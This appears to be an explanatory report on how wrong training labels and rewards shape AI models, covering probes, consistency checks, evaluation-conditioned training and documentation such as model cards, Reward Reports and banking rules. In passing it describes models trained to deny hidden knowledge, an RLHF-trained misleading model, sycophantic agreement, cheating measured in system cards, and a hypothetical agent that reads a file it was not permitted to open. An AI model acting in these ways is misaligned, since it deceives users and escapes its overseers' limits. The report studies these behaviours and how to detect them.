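A model trained on people's labels might learn to report the answer that its internal information supports, or it might learn to predict what the people would say. Christiano, Cotra and Xu called the first kind of model a "direct translator" and the second a "human simulator" in 2021. If the people are right about 90% of cases, both kinds of model give the same answers on those cases, so testing on them can't show which kind was learned.

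Developers can test the model on cases where the labellers are known to be wrong. In the reading task, for example, they could collect 100 questions that evaluators with three minutes got wrong and evaluators with unlimited time got right. A model trained on the hurried verdicts would get most of these right if it had learned the truth and most of them wrong if it had learned to imitate the hurried evaluators. Guessing would get about 50 right. Since the questions are probably harder than average, they should also test a second copy of the model, trained on the unhurried answers instead. If that copy scores 80 and the first model scores 25, difficulty alone can't explain the gap.

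This test can't reveal a mistake that everybody makes, including the people with unlimited time.

#### Consistency checks

A developer can find some of a model's errors without knowing any correct answers by looking for contradictions. Suppose the developer takes 500 pairs of essays and asks the model, in separate conversations, whether essay A is better than essay B and whether B is better than A. If the model answers yes to both questions for 60 pairs, at least one answer for each of those pairs is wrong. That makes at least 60 wrong answers out of 1,000, an error rate of at least 6%.

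Consistency checks can't put an upper limit on the error rate, because answers can be consistent and wrong. The people who guessed the sex of blog authors were perfectly consistent but right only 60% of the time on the test posts. A model that imitates human answers could pass every consistency check if the people it imitates are consistent.

#### Probes on quirky models

A linear probe classifies a statement as true or false using the network's internal computations rather than its answers. It multiplies each number the network computes while processing the statement by a weight and adds up the results. If the total is high, the probe classifies the statement as true. Developers can choose the weights using statements they are sure about. They can also choose them without labels, by searching for weights that give a statement and its negation opposite totals.

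*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) studied models trained to make systematic errors. Because the researchers chose the errors, they knew when an output was wrong. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), linear probes could recover the correct answers from these models even when their outputs were wrong. Training a model to give wrong answers therefore doesn't necessarily erase the correct ones.

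The result may not carry over to unintended errors. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tried a probe that had an AUC of 0.993 on a model trained to write flawed programs when given a trigger. On their own model, which RLHF had made misleading, the probe was little better than guessing, even after they tried to improve it. Perhaps the model represented that its answers were wrong in a form the probe couldn't detect, or perhaps it didn't represent this at all, in which case no probe could have helped.

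In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) tested ways to uncover knowledge that models had been trained to deny having. They trained one model to behave as if it knew that the user was female but to deny this when asked. The most effective method was to write the opening words of a model's reply and let the model continue. As in the audits for hidden objectives, the researchers could check their results because they already knew what was hidden, which a developer with a real model would not know.

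#### From easy cases to hard ones

People can often label easy cases even when they can't label hard ones. A developer can train a model or a probe on the easy cases and hope that what it learns also holds for the hard ones.

The results depend on the model. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones. Its AUC was 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. The probe had an advantage over unsupervised methods here because it didn't need examples of malicious commands. When at least 99% of the commands available for training were safe, none of the other methods had an AUC above 0.75.

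A developer can use problems of intermediate difficulty to test whether a model trained on easy problems stays accurate on harder ones. Suppose experts can reliably grade mathematics problems up to level 6, and the model will be used on level 9. The developer could train on levels 1 to 3 and measure accuracy on levels 4, 5 and 6. If accuracy falls from 90% to 80% to 65%, the approach is already failing before level 9. If it stays at 90%, that is encouraging, but errors may begin only where the experts can no longer follow the solutions. The developer should also compare the model's mistakes on levels 4 to 6 with those of a less skilled grader, since a model that imitates people may make the same ones.

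### Evaluation-conditioned training

The methods so far try to overcome the labeller's mistakes without telling the model about them. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a description of the evaluator to every training prompt. At deployment, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any used in training. This resembles inoculation prompting, but the description varies with the quality of the feedback, so the model can learn how its behaviour should change with the evaluator.

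In one experiment, researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on politically slanted articles. Each training prompt included the article's slant, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and none of the articles was neutral. The researchers then tested the model by asking it for an unbiased perspective.

In the other experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to say whether a user had added two one-digit numbers correctly. When the user was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for saying so and a reward of s for agreeing. During training, s varied between 0.5 and 1.5, and the prompt expressed it as a "suggestibility level" between 33% and 100%. During testing, the prompt gave a level of 0%.

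The researchers compared this training with two controls, one without descriptions and one that assigned the descriptions at random:

| | No description | Random description | Correct description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of political responses judged even-handed | 49.8% | 49.4% | 64.8% |
| Sums wrongly approved | 47.9% | 47.6% | 21.6% |
| Sums judged correctly | 51.5% | 48.4% | 73.8% |

About half of the users' sums were wrong, and the models in the control groups approved nearly all of those. The random descriptions didn't help, so not just any extra text in the prompt would have worked.

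The political result should be read with some caution, because a Claude model graded the responses and a closely related one had written the training articles. The original Llama model was more even-handed than any of the trained ones, at 82.0%, so describing the evaluator only partly prevented the damage from the slanted articles.

The arithmetic result is less reliable than the averages suggest, because only six of the nine training runs learned to use the description. The other three kept agreeing with users. The feedback was also better than it looks, since correcting the user earned more reward than agreeing whenever s was below 1, which covered half of the training range. For a model that could read the level, the feedback contained plenty of evidence that strict evaluators reward the truth. Without the level, correcting and agreeing earned the same reward on average, so training did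 not push the model to stop agreeing. The political experiment is the harder test because its training data contained no example of the desired behaviour.

#### Can the description be wrong too?

Developers who can't specify the right reward may not be able to describe their evaluators accurately either. Harris and colleagues accept that the descriptions will contain errors and that a model may learn from those errors. But they argue that describing how one gives feedback is easier than giving feedback that reflects what one wants, and that the method only has to improve on ordinary training.

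The reply is convincing for faults that developers know about. "The evaluator had three minutes and didn't read the whole passage" is a simple and accurate description, while giving every evaluator enough time would be expensive. But the reply doesn't help with unknown faults. If nobody has noticed that evaluators prefer confident answers, no description will mention it, and the model may keep giving confident answers to the ideal evaluator.

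A model might also ignore a description of an evaluator that couldn't exist and behave as it would for real evaluators. Harris and colleagues expect models to take such descriptions seriously to some extent, but are unsure.

Developers can partly test for this without knowing any correct answers by giving the model the same questions with different descriptions. In the arithmetic experiment, the model approved more wrong sums as the stated suggestibility rose, while the control models hardly changed. If a model's answers don't change at all, it has not learned to use the description. If they do change, developers still need some questions with known answers to find out whether the change makes them more accurate.

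## What should the documentation of such a model record?

People who buy or use a model need a description of whoever graded it, similar to the one that evaluation-conditioned training gives the model. They can't interpret a reported accuracy without knowing how often the labels behind it were wrong.

Several proposed documents could hold this information. A datasheet (Gebru and colleagues) describes a dataset, and a model card (Mitchell and colleagues, 2019) describes a trained model and its performance. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) added a third document, which describes what a system optimises and how its effects change once people use it. A Reward Report is intended to supplement the other two, and can refer readers to a datasheet for the details of a fixed test set and to a model card for the results on it.

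Labelling faults fit most naturally in the datasheet, but many people will read only the model card. Gilbert and colleagues object that model cards don't record why developers chose a learning algorithm, what they expect from it, or what evidence would challenge their assumptions. In a Reward Report, developers describe the objective itself, how they measure it, and which cases of reward hacking they know about.

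### How an accurate model card can mislead

*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert, 2023) describes the best-known example of a model card. The card covers a program that detects smiles in CelebA, a public set of face photographs. It uses the program's false positives and false negatives to check for bias by age, gender and race.

All such error rates depend on the labels. Suppose the people who labelled the photographs mistook wrinkles for a smile in 10% of the older faces that weren't smiling, and the program learned to make exactly the same mistakes. The card would then report no false positives for any age group, although the true rate for older people is 10%.

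Breaking results down by group can even make the worst group look like the best. In the earlier example of 1,000 hospital scans, model B learned to copy the wrong diagnoses recorded by a mobile unit. Its card would list an accuracy of 95% overall, 94% on ordinary scans and 100% on the unit's scans. Each figure is an accurate measure of how often the model matches the labels, but a hospital that relied on these figures might send more patients to the unit, where the model is always wrong. The algorithm studied by Obermeyer and colleagues could have had an equally reassuring card, because it predicted costs about as well for Black patients as for White ones.

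A less misleading model card would replace "accuracy" with "agreement with the diagnosis recorded at the scanner". It would also give the estimated label error rate for each group and, if someone has audited a random sample, the model's accuracy on that sample. Developers who haven't estimated the error rate should write "not measured", because readers may take a blank to mean there are no errors.

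A separate card for each model can also miss errors that pass from one model to another. Mehta and colleagues give the example of BlenderBot 3, a chatbot from Meta that combines several models. One model, which separates hostile users from well-meaning ones, depends on user feedback, crowdworker ratings and safety classifiers that process those ratings. If the safety classifiers make systematic mistakes, the hostile-user model may learn them and would still score well against the resulting labels.

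### The sections of a Reward Report

A Reward Report has six sections:

| Section | Main contents |
|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, when the reward is in use, and whom to contact |
| Optimization intent | The system's goal, the metrics in the reward, the metrics left out and why, and known reward hacking |
| Institutional interface | Whom the system affects, and how they can contest its decisions |
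| Implementation | How developers built the reward, how they measure its parts, and when those measurements are valid |
| Evaluation | Tests before deployment, how far their results apply to real use, and any unexpected behaviour since |
| System maintenance | When to revise the report, which events require an earlier revision, and a log of changes |

The question about omitted metrics could expose some faults before training. Anyone filling in the report for the legal model trained by Sahoo and Shenk would have had to explain why correct answers were not part of the reward.

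Other questions are easier to answer without revealing much. The report includes a question about biases that might arise in measuring the reward, but none about the error rate. A developer could write that unit tests sometimes reject correct programs, and readers wouldn't know whether that happens 1% or 30% of the time. The question about known failures covers past reward hacking in the same field and how the current system avoids it. That wording encourages reassuring answers, so developers should also list the exploits they found in their own training runs and say which remain.

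#### Why developers revise it after deployment

Gilbert and colleagues distinguish three kinds of feedback. In control feedback, a system responds to its current situation, as when a chatbot chooses its next words based on the conversation so far. In behaviour feedback, the system itself changes, as when developers retrain it on users' ratings. In exogenous feedback, the world around the system changes in response to it. Developers can't fully predict exogenous feedback, so a report written before launch will be incomplete.

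A correct report on a predictive policing program can become false even if nobody changes the program, the reward or the report. The first report might accurately state that the crime records used as labels came from patrols planned by police officers. A year later, many of the records would come from patrols that the program had chosen.

Developers therefore schedule revisions and name events that require an earlier one, such as a metric crossing a safety threshold or a demand for an audit from a group with the right to make one. The log preserves earlier reports so readers can compare what the developers expected with what happened. Gilbert and colleagues consider this log the key difference from other kinds of documentation.

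#### Evidence of use

The original paper includes reports on BlenderBot 3, the game-playing program MuZero, the film recommender MovieLens and a traffic-control project called Flow. Gilbert and colleagues worked with BlenderBot 3's designers on its report, which raised questions such as how often Meta would retrain the language model and which outputs would lead Meta to take the chatbot offline.

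These examples show that people can fill in the form, but its inventors were the ones who filled it in. Better evidence would be a report that a company has kept up to date on its own product for several years, including entries that embarrass the company.

Mehta and colleagues, who include one of the inventors of Reward Reports, acknowledge that the reports can't track a system's performance over time. They suggest adding regular scores from standard tests, along with user feedback sorted into categories. These additions would help detect a sudden decline, but users may approve of wrong answers, so the report would still need results from an audited sample.

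Documentation can also become a formality. Since 1970, US agencies have had to write environmental impact statements for major projects, and Mehta and colleagues argue that these came to justify projects instead of holding anyone to account. They see the same risk in filings about algorithms. Two researchers who read part of a Chinese filing on the social network Weibo's "hot search" algorithm found it so general that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have guessed its contents. The same is true of a statement like "The labels may contain some noise", whereas someone could test the claim that "Nurses missed 30% of urgent cases among patients who needed an interpreter".

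### What regulators ask for

#### The European Union

Article 10 of the EU AI Act covers the data behind "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in hiring and credit scoring. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025) quotes the requirement that training, validation and testing data be "to the best extent possible, free of errors" in view of the system's intended purpose. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67* reproduces an introductory passage of the Act that explicitly applies this standard to labels. The summary on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, which shows the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, omits the qualification and calls for data that are "free of errors".

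The qualification matters because a developer can rarely remove every error. It seems to allow for a developer who measured a 2% error rate, corrected what it could and documented the rest. A developer who never checked the labels would struggle to claim it had done its best. The reference to the intended purpose suggests that even accurate billing records could be inadequate as labels for illness. It is less clear how the article applies to a verifier that scores a model's outputs during training, since the text is about data sets.

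According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law has moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

#### US banking guidance

SR 26-2, the model risk guidance from the Federal Reserve and two other agencies, has a two-sentence passage on documentation. It says that good documentation supports continuity and helps a bank track recommendations and exceptions and repair faulty models, but it doesn't list what the documents should contain. A separate passage on conceptual soundness, one of the guidance's three components of validation, mentions documenting a model's assumptions and the selection of its data. A bank could explain in that part of its records that some loans labeled "repaid" were actually rolled over into new ones.

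The guidance isn't binding, so supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. A footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI (AI that can act by itself) and leaves each bank to choose suitable controls for them.

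On 4 November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a framework for examining banks' use of these excluded systems. OCC (2026) uses the term "super intelligence" in its title for what US law previously called artificial intelligence, not only for systems that surpass humans. One of the framework's sixteen components is "Documentation & Auditability". The framework is meant for the OCC's examiners, and Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that it creates no new expectations or enforceable standards for banks.

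Parts of the framework are still relevant to wrong labels and rewards. It bases the strength of controls on the consequences of a failure rather than the system's sophistication. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, data governance may also cover data that a system creates through its outputs, logs and user feedback. Those data can become the labels for the next model, so a bank should record which of them a person has checked.

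Under the framework, activity outside an approved purpose may also count as a control failure "even when the resulting output or action appears reasonable" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework*, 2026). Suppose an agent has to reconcile two sets of accounts and gets the right totals by copying them from a file it had no permission to open. Checking the totals would not reveal this, but a log of the agent's actions would.

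National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* advises banks to keep enough evidence, including inputs, tool use, human approvals and system changes, to reconstruct important outputs. This is the article's own advice, not an OCC requirement. The article also says the framework covers tests in which a language model acts as the judge. A bank that uses such tests should record how often the judge is wrong, as it would for human labels.

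### What outsiders can verify in a system card

AI companies often publish a system card, a long report on a new model's abilities and risks. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra includes some unflattering results. For example, a monitor that reads the model's chain of thought scored lower on Astra than on its predecessor. Outsiders can check some kinds of claims in such a card more fully than others.

Claims about a released model's behaviour are the easiest to test. METR ran its own tests to measure how often GPT-5.6 Sol cheats. Anyone with suitable tasks and access to a model can do the same, although the results may not apply to other tasks or later versions.

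Claims about training are much harder to check. To confirm OpenAI's belief that graders put no significant direct pressure on Astra's chain of thought, an outsider would need the graders' code and records of what the graders received during training. A company can instead share evidence with independent reviewers, as OpenAI did earlier with Redwood Research. The reviewers can check the company's reasoning, but they depend on the evidence it gives them.

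Counts of detected violations, such as those OpenAI published for Sol and Astra, are hard to interpret without an estimate of how many violations the monitor missed for each model. A model card should also show how the model's scores depend on how evaluators treat cheating, since that choice alone changed METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon from about 11 hours to over 270 hours.

Faults are easier to confirm in a public benchmark than in private training tasks, because anyone can compare a public problem's description with its tests. A company that finds similar faults in its private tasks could publish a few examples and the error rate in a random sample, even if it keeps the rest secret.

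### A specimen record

The example is for a fictional hospital model that flags emergency patients who may need to see a doctor urgently. It learned from the codes that nurses assign when patients arrive.

Doctors checked those codes in a random sample from 20,000 visits. They reviewed 400 of the 2,000 visits by patients who needed an interpreter and 600 of the other 18,000. The last column weights the two groups by their share of all visits.

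| | Needed an interpreter | Other patients | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent patients, according to the doctors | 80 of 400 | 120 of 600 | 20% |
| Urgent patients whom the nurses missed | 24 of 80 (30%) | 12 of 120 (10%) | 12% |
| Patients coded urgent whom the model flagged | 51 of 56 (91%) | 99 of 108 (92%) | 92% |
| All urgent patients whom the model flagged | 57 of 80 (71%) | 105 of 120 (88%) | 86% |

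A model card based on the nurses' codes would report that the model works almost equally well for both groups. Measured against the doctors' judgements, the gap between the groups is 16 points, because the model misses many of the patients the nurses missed.

The codes also make the share of correct flags look too low, at 64% when the true share is 68%. The model flagged 10% of the non-urgent patients in each group, and these flags are false alarms. But it also flagged some urgent patients whom the nurses had missed, and a comparison with the codes wrongly counts those flags as false alarms too.

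The hospital's record might read as follows:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended quantity | Whether the patient needed to see a doctor within an hour |
| Recorded quantity | Whether a nurse assigned an urgent code on arrival, before seeing the model's score |
| Direction of error | Nurses miss urgent patients. The audit found no urgent codes for non-urgent patients. |
| Rate of error | Nurses missed 30% of urgent patients who needed an interpreter (95% confidence interval 21% to 41%) and 10% of the others (6% to 17%). |
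| How we estimated the rate | Two doctors reviewed each sampled visit from January to March 2026 without seeing the nurse's code or the model's score. A third settled disagreements. Medical notes may omit symptoms that a patient couldn't explain, so the 30% is probably too low. |
| Metrics affected | Share of urgent patients flagged: 92% against the codes, 86% against the doctors' judgements, and only 71% for patients who needed an interpreter. Share of flags that are correct: 64% against the codes, 68% against the doctors' judgements. |
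| Permitted uses | Staff may use a high score to move a patient up the queue. They may not use a low score to delay anyone. A nurse reassesses every patient who needs an interpreter within 15 minutes, whatever the score. |
| Events that require a revision | Nurses start to see the score before they assign a code, or the hospital changes its definition of "urgent". |
| Finding that triggers withdrawal | In a quarterly audit of 400 patients who needed an interpreter, the model flagged fewer than 60% of the urgent ones. |

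The reassessment is necessary because moving some patients up the queue makes others wait longer, and the model is more likely to overlook urgent patients who need an interpreter.

The 60% withdrawal threshold allows for chance variation. In an audit of 80 urgent patients, a model that still flags 71% in the long run would fall below 60% only about 1% of the time, while a model that had declined to 50% would do so about 95% of the time. With a threshold of 70%, an unchanged model would fail more than a third of its audits.
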